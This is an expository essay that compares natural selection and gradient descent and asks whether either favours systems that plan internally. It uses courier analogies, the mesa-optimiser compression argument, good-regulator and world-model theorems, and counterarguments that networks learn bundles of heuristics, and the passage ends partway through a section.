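# Where deliberation comes from: how evolution and training produce planning-like behaviour

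## Deliberation, reaction and search, and the processes that produce them

Natural selection and gradient descent both build complex working systems through small improvements. Natural selection makes heritable traits more common in a population when those traits help their carriers survive and reproduce. Engineers use gradient descent to train artificial neural networks. A computer measures how far a network's outputs are from the desired ones, changes the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Neither process plans ahead. A mutation spreads because it helps its carriers now, regardless of what it might lead to a thousand generations later, and a training step reduces the error on the examples at hand. Yet natural selection has produced animals that appear to weigh their options before they move, and gradient descent has produced networks that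 play chess well and write working software.

Edward Wasserman's *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* (2025) starts with William Paley's 1802 argument that the eye, like a telescope, needed a designer. Charles Darwin answered that natural selection could shape the hinge of a mollusc's shell without one. Likewise, he thought that whoever first bred from a pigeon with a slightly larger tail had no idea that the fantail would result. The psychologist B. F. Skinner later extended the argument to learned behaviour, where rewards select among an individual's more or less accidental acts and produce what looks like intention.

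The *outer process* is the gradual, blind process that shapes a system, such as evolution or training. It can produce a shell hinge that works without any foresight. It is harder to tell what happens inside a crow or a chess network when it acts well. The outer process may have built a system that runs through possible futures before it acts, or one that just responds well because many past failures shaped its responses.

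### Deliberation and reaction

Oliver Sourbut (2022), in *Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour*, a series of essays on the AI Alignment Forum, breaks a decision into three steps. Each is a function in the mathematician's sense, something that takes inputs and returns an output:

- *Propose* takes the state of the system, including whatever it has perceived, and returns one or more candidates. Chance may play a part, so the same state can yield different candidates on different occasions.
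- *Promote* takes the state and the candidates and returns a weight for each candidate. The weight is usually a plain number, though in a committee, say, it may also matter who voted for what.
- *Act* takes the weighted candidates and returns activity in the world.

A candidate can be an action, a whole plan or a genome. Acting can mean picking one candidate and dropping the rest, but some systems only shift the weights and carry several candidates forward to the next round.

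Deliberation means producing two or more candidate courses of action, weighing them, and acting on the result. If there is only ever one candidate, promotion is unnecessary and the three steps become one, which Sourbut calls a reaction. A thermostat reacts because it switches the heating on when the room is cold, without ever producing an alternative.

Sourbut calls the analysis speculative and concedes that it feels vacuous to some extent. Even a rock counts as reacting, because it has a single fixed proposal, which is to behave as a rock does. The looseness of the definition of deliberation seems more troublesome. *Deliberation Everywhere*, a later essay in the series that also finds deliberation in climbing plants and ant colonies, counts a game-playing program as deliberating "in a very basic way" if it computes a score for each of four buttons and presses the one with the highest score.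 This fits the definition, but the program has a fixed menu and may not represent what any button leads to. The definition requires comparison but doesn't specify whether the things compared are possible futures.

### Three couriers

Picture a town of 100 junctions joined by streets. A courier works there and must be able to reach any junction from any other.

One courier carries a table. Each row is a junction, each column is a destination, and each cell gives the next turn to take. At every junction, the courier looks up the cell for that junction and the destination, then makes the turn.

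Another courier uses rules of thumb, or *heuristics*, which take little effort to apply and usually give a good answer without the courier having to work out consequences. This courier heads towards the destination, prefers main roads, and makes for the nearest bridge if the river is in the way. Most deliveries go fine, but now and then the rules lead into a dead end.

The last courier has a map and a route-finding procedure. Before setting off, the courier traces possible routes outward from the current junction, adding up their lengths street by street. The courier crosses out any route that reaches a junction by a longer way than another route already has, and continues until the shortest route to the destination is clear.

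An onlooker would have trouble telling these people apart. If a careful clerk filled in the table, the courier with the table takes exactly the same turns as the courier with the map. The two have the same *policy*, which is the mapping from situations to actions that a system carries out, but they choose each turn in different ways.

Search, look-ahead and planning are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. *Search* means generating candidates and comparing them, and an *inner search* happens inside the finished system before it acts. A courier who glances down the four streets at a junction and takes the one that looks widest has searched, without considering what lies further on. *Look-ahead* means representing future states or moves and using them to choose the present one. A courier who has only ever known one route to the station, and crosses to the left-hand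 pavement now because that route turns left two streets later, is looking ahead without comparing alternatives. *Planning* means forming sequences of future actions and judging them by their predicted consequences, as the courier with the map does. An experiment on an animal or a network can therefore establish look-ahead without establishing whether the subject plans.

### Selection and control

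Abram Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, makes a related distinction between two kinds of process that people call optimisation. A *selection* process can try any member of a space of possibilities, gets an evaluation of each one it tries, and is judged only on its final output. Demski's typical case is simulated annealing, a computer procedure that repeatedly alters a candidate solution and tests the result. A *control* process has a single run and adjusts its actions as it goes. Every action counts, and an early action can change which later ones are available.

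A thermostat is a simple example of control. A sensor reads the temperature, a switch responds, the room warms up, and the sensor reads again. Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which follows only one path through the air. *Control vs Selection*, an essay that builds on Demski's, describes a selection version of the missile, a device that could teleport its user to any point in space and back, trying points until one was the target.

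One can contain the other. A chess program is a controller with respect to the game, because it cannot take a move back, but it chooses each move by comparing many possible moves internally. Demski considers this the best known way to build powerful controllers. However, the search can give poor results when the model it uses is inaccurate. The courier, for example, chooses a route on the map but has to walk it in the town, so if the map doesn't show that a bridge is closed, the route that looks best can be a poor one.

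Demski also points out that a guided missile may contain a simple model of where its target is going without doing any search, because a formula converts the model's output directly into a course. So finding a model of the world inside a system doesn't show that the system searches.

Demski does not formally define selection and control, and ends the essay admitting to being "somewhat confused". One attempted definition treats selection as work done offline, where only the end result matters, and control as work done live. Natural selection does not fit this definition, because Demski considers it a clear case of selection but it runs entirely live. The rough distinction is enough here.

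### How natural selection works

In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Rudy Arthur (2026) quotes the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. Where these conditions hold, a cycle repeats by itself. Parents produce offspring whose genes differ slightly from their own, through copying errors and, in sexual species, reshuffling. Some offspring survive the weather and predators they meet and leave many descendants, while others leave none, so the next generation has a slightly different mix of genes.

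The change in one generation is easy to write down. If a share *p* of a population of finches has long beaks, and a long beak gives a fitness advantage *s*, the share changes by

Δp = sp(1 − p) / (1 + sp)

A variant with a 5 per cent advantage gains about 1.2 percentage points in a generation if half the finches have it, but only about 0.05 points if one in a hundred does. The process lacks foresight in the exact sense that everything on the right-hand side of the formula describes the present generation.

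The process is slow, but it keeps its gains, which makes a large difference. Arthur works through an example from the biologist Richard Dawkins, a combination lock with 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters, and a single correct phrase. Somebody who spins all the wheels once a second, starting afresh every time, can expect to wait about 10²⁵ years. If they can leave each wheel alone once its letter is right, the expected number of tries falls to about 23 × 26, or 598, which takes ten minutes, even if the letters have to come right in order. Arthur adds that natural selection has no target phrase. He uses the lock to compare how long chance would take to arrive at something very improbable with and without keeping its gains.

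### How gradient descent works

An artificial neural network takes in numbers that represent something, such as the pieces on a chessboard or the words of a sentence, and puts them through a series of *layers*. Each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by adjustable numbers called *weights*, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer. One run from input to output is called a *forward pass*.

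Because a network has a fixed number of layers, one forward pass allows only a fixed number of steps in sequence, however hard the problem. Any search inside the network has to finish within those steps or continue over several passes. A language model makes one pass for each word or word fragment it writes. Some game-playing networks keep numbers from one pass to the next, which gives them more steps.

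Training usually starts from random weights. The computer takes a batch of examples, runs a forward pass on each, and computes the *loss*, a number that grows with the error. It then works backwards through the layers to find out, for every weight at once, how the loss would change if that weight rose a little. This list of sensitivities is the gradient. Last, it moves every weight a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and fetches the next batch. In symbols the step is

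s → s − η∇L

where *s* stands for all the weights together, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets how far to move.

Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and its loss is (w − 3)², so the ideal weight is 3. If training starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, the gradient is −6 and the first step moves the weight to 0.6. The gradient there is −4.8, so the next step moves the weight to 1.08. The steps get shorter as the weight approaches 3. Real networks have millions or billions of weights and a much more irregular loss, and the computer only estimates the gradient from the current batch, but each step has this form. When a network learns a game, there is no list of correct answers to compare with, so programmers derive the loss from the rewards the network receives as it plays.

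### How close the two processes are

Evolution and gradient descent are closely related under idealised conditions. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses a simple version of evolution. The algorithm adds a small random number to every weight of a network and keeps the change if the loss does not rise. If the loss rises, it keeps the change with a probability that falls exponentially with the size of the rise, and otherwise restores the old weights. The algorithm never computes a gradient, but as the mutations shrink towards zero, the average path of the weights over many runs approaches the path of gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a mutation and β measures how strictly the algorithm rejects increases in loss.

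Engineers exploit the same fact in evolution strategies, a family of training methods that scatter random variants around the current network. These too approximate gradient descent, according to *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2025). Biology reached a similar formula by its own road. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) points to an equation that Russell Lande published in the 1970s,

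Δz̄ = G∇ln W̄

in which the average traits of a population, z̄, move uphill on the logarithm of mean fitness, W̄, by an amount that depends on the heritable variation available, G. That is gradient ascent, which is gradient descent with the sign flipped.

The similarity between evolution and gradient descent is limited. Whitelam and colleagues proved their result for a single network with no population and no mixing of genes, and they state that more elaborate evolutionary schemes do not reduce to simple gradient descent. Their proof also assumes vanishingly small mutations, unlike those in real organisms. Real organisms also change the conditions for one another's success, so the traits that selection favours can shift as a population evolves.

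In practice, the biggest difference is in the feedback. In natural selection, genes vary at random, and the only feedback is how many offspring each animal leaves. That number depends on all the animal's genes together and on luck, so it takes a great many lives to separate the effect of a useful gene from the effects of its neighbours. Gradient descent computes a separate correction for each weight from every batch, then applies all the corrections in a single step.

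Natural selection and gradient descent also shape different things. Quintin Pope (2023) writes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the animals of a species go through many billions of steps of learning within one generation, but what they learned is lost when they die. Natural selection is left with only a slight change in the balance of traits. In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question on the forum LessWrong, CuriousApe11 (2023) concluded that selection settles the layout of the brain and its rules for learning, while gradient descent does the learning itself, and so should be compared with what happens in a brain during a lifetime. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, largely agreed in reply, but noted that another school, which includes Steven Pinker, gives learning within a lifetime a smaller role. The disagreement matters for the origin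 of planning because an animal that plans may owe the ability to its genes, to its own experience, or to some mixture that is hard to untangle. In a network trained from random weights, the ability can only have come from the training and the layout that the engineers chose.

### Learning with and without a model

Animals and machines learn from reward in two broad ways. In *model-free* learning, the learner estimates how much reward each action has led to in each situation, and adjusts the estimate after every outcome. A courier could do this with a table that scores each turn, slightly raising the scores of the turns along a route after a quick delivery and slightly lowering them after a slow one. The table may eventually become excellent, though it doesn't record which street leads where. A *model-based* learner does keep that record, and uses it when choosing an action to work out what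 each option would lead to.

When a bridge closes, a model-based courier who hears the news removes the bridge from the map and works out new routes. A model-free courier can't use the news itself. This courier lowers the marks beside the turns that lead to the bridge only as deliveries go wrong, and turns earlier in the route may keep their good marks even longer.

These terms do not exactly match the earlier ones. The courier whose table came from a clerk with a map has only stored responses, but model-free learning did not produce them. A model-based system can also work without search, as Demski's missile does.

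### Does the process search, and does its product?

Natural selection fits Sourbut's three steps quite well. Mutation proposes candidates, differences in reproduction promote some over others, and the next generation is the resulting act. A single step of gradient descent has only one candidate, so in these terms it is a reaction. *Deliberation Everywhere* attributes the step's success to the quality of that one proposal, because the slope of the loss is such a good guide to where to go next that comparing alternatives is unnecessary. Natural selection's proposals are about as crude as possible, and it relies on enormous numbers of them.

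The essay *Optimisation* distinguishes behaviour guided by predictions from behaviour shaped by selection, and classes gradient descent as selection. One reader objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no rejection and no competition. Another replied that following the gradient could be seen as selecting the best of all the small steps available. Both descriptions fit the same arithmetic, and choosing between them does not change the trained network's weights.

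Whether a process searches does not settle whether its product does. Suppose that every year the town copies the tables of the fastest couriers with a few random changes and discards the rest. That process is a search, but each courier still only looks up the next turn. Suppose instead that engineers train a network on deliveries by gradient descent. No step of the training compares two candidates, but the final weights might still carry out something like the route-finding procedure of the courier with the map. They might also amount to a compressed table or a large set of rules of thumb. Good deliveries would be consistent with any of the three.

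Programmers can also write the search themselves, as they do in conventional chess programs. When nobody has written it in, it is harder to tell whether a system deliberates. In Sourbut's 2022 survey of artificial systems, designers had supplied the structure for every clear example of deliberation, and it was unclear whether any system had learned to deliberate by itself. Finding out requires looking inside the network or testing how it behaves when its environment changes, for example when a few bridges are closed.

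## The case that selection favours an inner search

A network that delivers parcels well might contain a table, rules of thumb or a search. One reason to expect a search is that it takes up less room. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known version of this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an *optimiser* only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none. When an outer process such as training produces an optimiser, they call that optimiser a *mesa-optimiser*, from a Greek word meant as the opposite of "meta".

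### The compression argument

The first premise is that some tasks require a complex policy. In chess and Go, a full list of a good player's responses would be far too long to write out, because there are so many positions and a small change in one can change the right move. Noughts and crosses can be played perfectly with a handful of rules, so a search would add nothing.

The second premise is that outer processes favour simple programs. Engineers often penalise large weights, or make parts of a network share the same weights. Neural networks also tend to fit simple functions to their data without any such penalty. A network's capacity is also limited, so a more compact policy leaves more room for improving performance.

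John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, adds a counting argument. If a policy depends on only some of the weights, the others can take any value without changing it. Suppose a network has 100 weights with ten possible values each. A policy that fixes 20 of them leaves 10⁸⁰ settings that work, and a policy that fixes 30 leaves 10⁷⁰. Training is much more likely to find the simpler policy, because ten billion times as many settings produce it.

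The third premise is that a search is a short way to write a complex policy. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that has to output a path through one very long maze. If the path has 10,000 forks, listing the turns takes 10,000 letters, L or R, while a program that solves mazes in general takes a few hundred characters. An outer process that strongly favours short programs could therefore produce a general maze-solver even if training included only that one maze.

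The premise about simplicity is the most doubtful of the three for neural networks. Hubinger and colleagues think that a hypothetical trainer looking for the shortest source code might well find a search algorithm, but they are less sure how far real training methods would. A program can state a loop in one line and run it a thousand times, but within a single forward pass a network needs another layer for each repetition, so a short program may need many weights.

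The premise that selection favours compact designs has better support in animals than in networks trained by gradient descent. A genome guides a brain's growth without specifying each connection, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this bottleneck pushes selection towards compact designs. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck because it sets each weight directly.

### Counting what the couriers store

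In the town of 100 junctions, the courier's table needs 100 × 99 = 9,900 entries, one for each pairing of a junction with a destination elsewhere in town. If four streets meet at every junction, the town has 200 streets. The courier with the map needs 200 lines, each giving two junctions and a length, plus one route-finding procedure of perhaps thirty lines.

Measured in bits, the table is two or three times as long as the map and procedure together, rather than forty times, because its entries are shorter. Each cell picks one of four turns, which takes 2 bits, so the table needs 19,800 bits. Each line of the map needs about 7 bits for each of its two junctions and, say, 8 for the length, so the map needs 4,400. The procedure might add a few thousand more.

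Whether the table takes less space than the map and route-finding procedure depends on the size of the town. With 10 junctions, the table has 90 cells and takes 180 bits, less than the procedure alone. With 10,000 junctions, the table has almost 100 million cells, while the map has 20,000 streets and the procedure is the same length.

Changes to the town matter even more. If any one of the 200 streets might be closed on a given day, a courier who relies on tables needs a separate table for each closure, for a total of 1.98 million cells. There are 19,900 ways to close two streets, and the tables for those take 197 million cells, while the courier with the map only has to cross out two lines.

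However, this count only shows that a search is more compact than a table. The courier who uses rules of thumb carries perhaps a dozen, which take up less room than the map, and most of that courier's deliveries go fine. Similarly, Alex Altair (2024) points out in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* that anyone who keeps to the left-hand wall of a maze without loops reaches the end. That rule is very short and involves no comparison of routes. Compression favours a search over rules like this only when the task requires something they can't provide, such as the shortest route through a town full of loops. A search also takes time at every decision, which is a disadvantage where computation is limited.

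### Why variety should matter

Hubinger and colleagues also argue from the variety of situations a system meets. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Ten bits narrow about a thousand policies to one.

Suppose an outer process can supply P bits in total, and the world contains N situations that each need a different policy. The process can put its bits into tuning the system for each situation. It can also build a search that supplies x bits of its own in whichever situation comes up, at a cost of f(x) bits. Each situation then receives

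(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in all, and the model assumes that the outer process arrives at the x that makes this total largest. The N situations have to share the tuning, but each gets the full benefit of the search.

As an invented example, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x². With one situation, the best x is half a bit, so nearly all the optimisation comes from the outer process. With 100 situations, the best x is 50. Building that search takes 2,500 bits, and the remaining 7,500 provide 75 bits of tuning per situation. The total is 125 bits per situation, compared with 100 without a search. With 200 situations, it is best to put all 10,000 bits into the search, which gives 100 bits per situation, compared with 50 without it.

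Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with "many questionable simplifying assumptions". The assumption that every situation needs a completely different policy looks especially strong. A rule such as "head for the nearest bridge" helps with thousands of journeys, so tuning for one journey usually helps with others. The model also assumes that building a search takes the same effort however many situations there are.

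Hubinger and colleagues expected search to arise only in some systems. In 2019 engineers typically spent far more computation on training a network than on running it, which Hubinger and colleagues thought favoured networks made of finely tuned heuristics. But they thought a network that learned to play chess well, without a search written in by programmers, would plausibly have to learn something like one. They also thought search could arise for a reason unrelated to storage. People plan, so a system that learns to predict people may need some machinery for planning, which it could then use for its own choices.

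### Search that does not list whole plans

Wentworth argued in 2022 that people and good path-finding programs search by narrowing down the options in steps, not by listing complete plans and scoring each one. Many people picture search as the listing method, which is usually very inefficient, and some therefore conclude that training is unlikely to produce search. Somebody planning a trip to the shops might instead notice that free time is scarce, find a gap in the calendar, and then choose whichever shop is closest to where they will be. Each step rules out a huge number of trips, and they can work out the exact route and the space in the car later.

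Wentworth defines *general-purpose search* as a process that takes a goal from a wide range of goals and returns a plan that achieves it. Such a process is *retargetable*, meaning that it can pursue a new goal when only the goal's description changes. The courier with the map uses the same procedure to reach the hospital as to reach the station.

An efficient search usually needs heuristics. Wentworth argues that a system can derive them by dropping constraints from the problem, instead of storing a large set of specialised rules. For example, if a courier ignores the buildings, the shortest way to the station is a straight line, and no route along real streets can be shorter.

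Suppose the courier has traced one route for 300 metres to the market, which is 400 metres from the station in a straight line. Another route has gone 200 metres to the quarry, which is 900 metres from the station. The market route must be at least 700 metres long in total, and the quarry route at least 1,100, so the courier works on the market route first. If that route reaches the station in 800 metres, the courier doesn't need to check the quarry route any further. The path-finding method A* (pronounced "A star") works this way.

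The straight-line rule suits the town and helps with any start and destination, not just trips to the station. Wentworth expects heuristics that work across goals to be common because an environment's constraints, such as limited time or walking speed, affect many goals at once. A system can therefore reuse its heuristics when the goal changes.

An agent can also reuse its search procedure. To cross town, a courier might first look for a route to the bridge, which can be saved for next time, and then for a route from the bridge to the destination. The same procedure can find both routes if it accepts different start and end points. If it were built for a single destination, the courier would need a separate procedure for each part of the journey. Wentworth concludes that selection for compactness should favour a retargetable search over a fixed one.

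This is why Wentworth expects varied training to matter. For a system that only ever has to travel from one house to the station, the most compact solution is to memorise one route. If its tasks keep changing, it accumulates specialised solutions, which a few general procedures can replace. His main example is humans, who can work out how to do an unfamiliar job.

People are only one example, though, and the broad definition makes the prediction harder to test. A system that relies mostly on saved routes and local rules, with a little search to connect them, could count as a general-purpose searcher, but someone who expects networks to be bundles of heuristics might predict much the same system. Giving the system a new goal is a better test than watching it do its usual job, because stored responses to old goals may be useless for a new one.

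### Can behaviour prove what is inside?

The couriers with the table and the map show that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so there can be no proof that anything that behaves like a planner must plan internally. An argument about what selection tends to favour is much weaker than such a proof would be.

In 2019 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He meant an architecture with something like a model of the world, a goal, and a search for an output that the model predicts will lead to the goal. He admitted that the question was not well specified, and wanted to know if some definitions would make the answer true and useful.

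The obvious counterexample is a giant lookup table. It lists every possible history of observations and gives the right action for each, so it behaves exactly like the agent it copies, but it contains no search. Garrabrant replied that filling in the table may have required an agent-like process. In the town, a clerk with a map did that work. Writing out every possible table would avoid the need for a clerk, but then something would have to pick out the good one. His longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to somebody's attention.

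One reader asked about the Sphex wasp, known for doing the same thing whenever it meets the same stimulus. The reader wondered whether the wasp is an agent or only part of a larger one that did its searching through generations of ancestral wasps. Garrabrant was inclined to count evolution as agent-like architecture. On that view, the conjecture can be true even though the wasp itself may only react, because the search can happen in the outer process. He also suspected that evolution couldn't get much beyond wasp-like behaviour without building an inner search, but offered no proof.

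Altair tried to exclude lookup tables by their length. In his set-up, a policy receives an observation, updates its memory and acts, and the environment responds with another observation. Each policy runs in every environment of a varied class and gets a score for its overall performance. A table needs a row for each history of observations, so with ten possible observations at each step, a table covering 20 steps needs 10²⁰ rows. Altair therefore discards every policy above a certain description length, along with every policy whose performance is too far below the ideal.

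Altair then asks how agent-like the remaining policies must be. His working idea of agent structure has three parts: a model of the world, a planning module that finds candidate actions and predicts their outcomes, and a representation of the agent's values. If this structure could be scored from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent, he would like a formula for the lowest score a policy can have, given its length, running time and performance. He hopes this minimum approaches 1 as the policies run for longer and the requirements get stricter. The length limit must stay high enough to allow at least one real agent.

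Most of this remains undefined, including the score for agent structure. Altair says the idea is not yet a conjecture, because there is no precise statement to prove or refute. He accepts that some policies might perform perfectly in the long run with no agent structure, and would find a proof of that equally exciting. *Agent structure problem*, a page on the wiki of the research group Dovetail, still describes the idea as a "pre-formal conjecture". Mathematicians have made more progress on one part of the structure, the model of the world.

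### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results has a famous title. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator R, such as a greenhouse heater, and a system S, such as the weather outside. Together they determine an outcome Z, the temperature in the greenhouse. Regulation succeeds when the entropy of the outcome,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

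is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero when the outcome is always the same.

Conant and Ashby assume in their proof that the system's states occur with fixed probabilities, that the regulator's response can depend directly on the state, and that the state and response together determine the outcome. For simplicity, they also assume that all the best regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes.

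Suppose that on cold nights the heater sometimes comes on, which keeps the greenhouse warm, and sometimes stays off, which lets it freeze. One of these outcomes is at least as common overall as the other. If the heater always produced that outcome on cold nights, the outcomes would be less spread out, so the original heater was not optimal. In an optimal regulator, then, all responses to a given state lead to the same outcome. Dropping all but one of them does not change the outcomes, so the simplest optimal regulator has one response to each state of the system.

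In Conant and Ashby's theorem, "model" means only a mapping from states to responses. A heater that comes on when it is cold and goes off when it is mild is a model in this sense. They acknowledge that other regulators can be just as successful without being models, but call them unnecessarily complex. Success here means low entropy in the outcomes, whether or not they are good, so a device that reliably froze the plants would count as a perfect regulator.

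In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) objects that under the original theorem, a regulator could simply copy its input to its output and still count as a model. He proposes conditions under which a regulator must store information about the world. For example, a courier might hear the morning's traffic report before learning the destination, and have only a small notebook to record it in. If the courier has to choose the best route every time, the notebook must hold everything in the report that could matter for some destination. To save space, it should hold nothing else.

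Wentworth proves that the courier's notes must exactly match the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign to the state of the town after hearing the report, if the possible destinations are varied enough that any difference in those probabilities affects some journey. The proof relies on limited storage and varied tasks, much as the compression argument does. But the theorem concerns only what the courier writes down, and leaves open how the courier gets from the notes to a route.

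Others have extended the original theorem. Alfred Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, dropped the requirement that the state and the response together determine the outcome, which allows for chance. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment that it updates as observations arrive. The observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs can be trivial, so the theorem applies even to a thermostat and is a bad test for planning.

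### What a general agent must contain

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representation of it. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) examined whether a general agent could do without a world model. The term "world model" has no settled meaning, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses that range from learned simulators to video generators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an approximate table of the probabilities that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*.

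The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can see the whole state and can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. The probability that a given action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent's policy maps a goal and the history so far to a single action. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the bakery and then the school, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

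The agent must be competent at every goal up to some depth n, where n is more than 1. Its chance of success has to be at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any policy could achieve. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can query such a policy can work out each probability P in the environment with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a ferry leaves on time with probability 0.7. Turning left succeeds if at most k of the next ten ferries are on time, and turning right succeeds if more than k are. When k is 6, turning left has a 35 per cent chance of success, so the agent should turn right. When k is 7, that chance rises to 62 per cent, so it should turn left. An observer who sees the agent switch at this point can infer from its choices alone that about 70 per cent of the ferries are on time.

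Longer goals give better estimates. For this ferry, if δ is 0.1, the error is guaranteed to be at most about 7 percentage points at a depth of 101, and about 0.7 points at 10,001. Depth 1 gives no useful guarantee. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent can be optimal at goals it must achieve in the next step while its policy reveals nothing about the probabilities.

They also tried the method on an agent in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error still fell at about the rate the theorem would suggest as the agent learned to handle deeper goals. This result is useful because the assumption is very demanding. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that no agent can be uniformly reliable on all possible goals in a complex environment, and proposes testing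 instead whether an agent has an accurate model of particular important steps.

### A model in a lookup table

Richens and colleagues' theorem applies to any sufficiently competent policy, whatever mechanism produces it, including a lookup table. Suppose each cell of the courier's table gives the next junction on the best route. If the cell for travelling from the market to the mill contains "bridge", there must be a street from the market to the bridge. Someone who read all 9,900 cells this way could draw every street that lies on one of the listed routes. The table therefore contains most or all of the map, but the courier who uses it only looks up the next junction.

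A table that covered all the long goals in the theorem would be vastly larger, but the same point holds. Richens and colleagues explicitly say they prove that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their conclusion that no "model-free" path leads to general agents rules out a general agent whose policy encodes nothing about how its world works. It does not rule out one that learned from reward alone, stores its responses, and never consults a model when it acts.

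*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) makes the gap even clearer by extending the theorem to agents that may act at random and see only part of their environment. It also shows that for agents that don't act at random, simpler goals are enough, each a choice between two sequences of subgoals. When the agent sees only part of its environment, an optimal policy for the goals in the proof chooses its first action carefully and then moves at random. This works because the goals set no deadline, and in a finite world where every state remains reachable, random movement eventually reaches every state. The agent needs to know which option is more likely to succeed, but it doesn't have to find a route. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less.

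A deadline would make efficient routes matter, and a limit on the policy's length would exclude a giant lookup table. Nobody has proved that selection under these two conditions would produce inner search. A proof would have to rule out other compact policies, including sets of rules and systems like Demski's guided missile, which uses a formula to calculate its course from a model of its target.

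## The case that selection favours stored responses and heuristics

A system can do a lot with simple rules. In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who held that the world is its own best model, built robots that wandered, avoided obstacles and followed corridors without planning. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991) he argued that most intelligent behaviour, including most of what people do, works this way.

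### Robots that only react

A robot of this type has a small circuit for each behaviour, such as wandering or stopping. Each circuit switches on when a few bits from the sensors meet its conditions, and fixed wiring determines which circuits override others. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, a reply to Brooks, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) imagines an insect that lives on sugar among slow predators. It wanders until it senses sugar, then feeds. If a predator comes too close, it runs, and if something looms straight ahead, a "stop short" circuit overrides the rest. Nothing in the insect predicts what feeding or running would lead to, though it seems to weigh food against safety.

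Kirsh accepts that stored responses and heuristics are enough for a startling amount of activity, and tries to explain when. In a jigsaw puzzle, the player can see or feel whether a piece fits, and placing one piece correctly never makes it harder to place another, so there is no need to look ahead. But in a town, a courier who always heads for the nearest bridge may end up in a dead end that wasn't visible from the junction where they went wrong.

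Kirsh thinks reacting works only where local cues are enough to pick actions that do no irreversible harm later. Elsewhere, a creature has to represent alternative courses of action to see which lead to traps or loops. One of his examples is making tea. Pouring and stirring need little thought, but how to load the tray depends on how many cups are still to come, how well they stack, and how stable they have to be on the way to the parlour.

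Brooks held a less extreme view than his title suggests. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review that shares the title, quotes his later explanation that such robots can contain "partial models of the world". He rejected traditional AI's detailed, objective models and any explicit representation of goals. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, argues that Brooks's systems have as much or as little representation as traditional ones, and differ instead in lacking central control. Because Brooks designed the circuits himself, his robots show that a collection of reactions can work well, but not that evolution or training would tend to produce one.

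### What gradient descent rewards

Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, makes that further claim about neural networks. He disputes the compression argument, which holds that selection favours search because a search is a short way to write a complex policy. Vendrov thinks the preference for short programs is a habit of human programmers rather than a general law. Programmers prefer them because their own time usually costs more than the computer's. Bogosort, an extreme example of a short but slow program, sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items.

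Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights to give the best approximate answers within fixed limits on computation and memory. Vendrov gives the example of a network limited to 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. A policy gains nothing by finishing early, because the network runs every layer anyway. But a search uses steps and memory that a better direct policy could have used. If a network spends 30 of its 50 steps working out where five possible moves lead, it has only 20 left for everything else.

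Training favours some kinds of simplicity, but Vendrov doubts that it favours short descriptions. Engineers often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step and so favours networks whose squared weights have a small sum. Suppose two inputs always carry the same signal, and the network must pass that signal on at full strength. It can give one input a weight of 1 and ignore the other, for a sum of squares of 1, or give each a weight of 0.5, for a sum of 0.5. Weight decay favours the second option, although the first has a shorter description.

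Vendrov has no experiment to support this argument, and admits that nobody really knows what kinds of program gradient descent selects in realistic settings. He guesses that "a diffuse bundle of heuristics" is more likely than a search.

### How many steps a route takes

In the town of 100 junctions, the courier with the table looks up one cell. A courier with a map can use a breadth-first search, which marks every junction one street away, then every unmarked junction two streets away, and so on until it reaches the destination. It visits each junction at most once, so it never visits more than 100. A naive tree search instead lists every possible sequence of turns. With three choices at each junction, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of ten turns, and they cover the same 100 junctions repeatedly.

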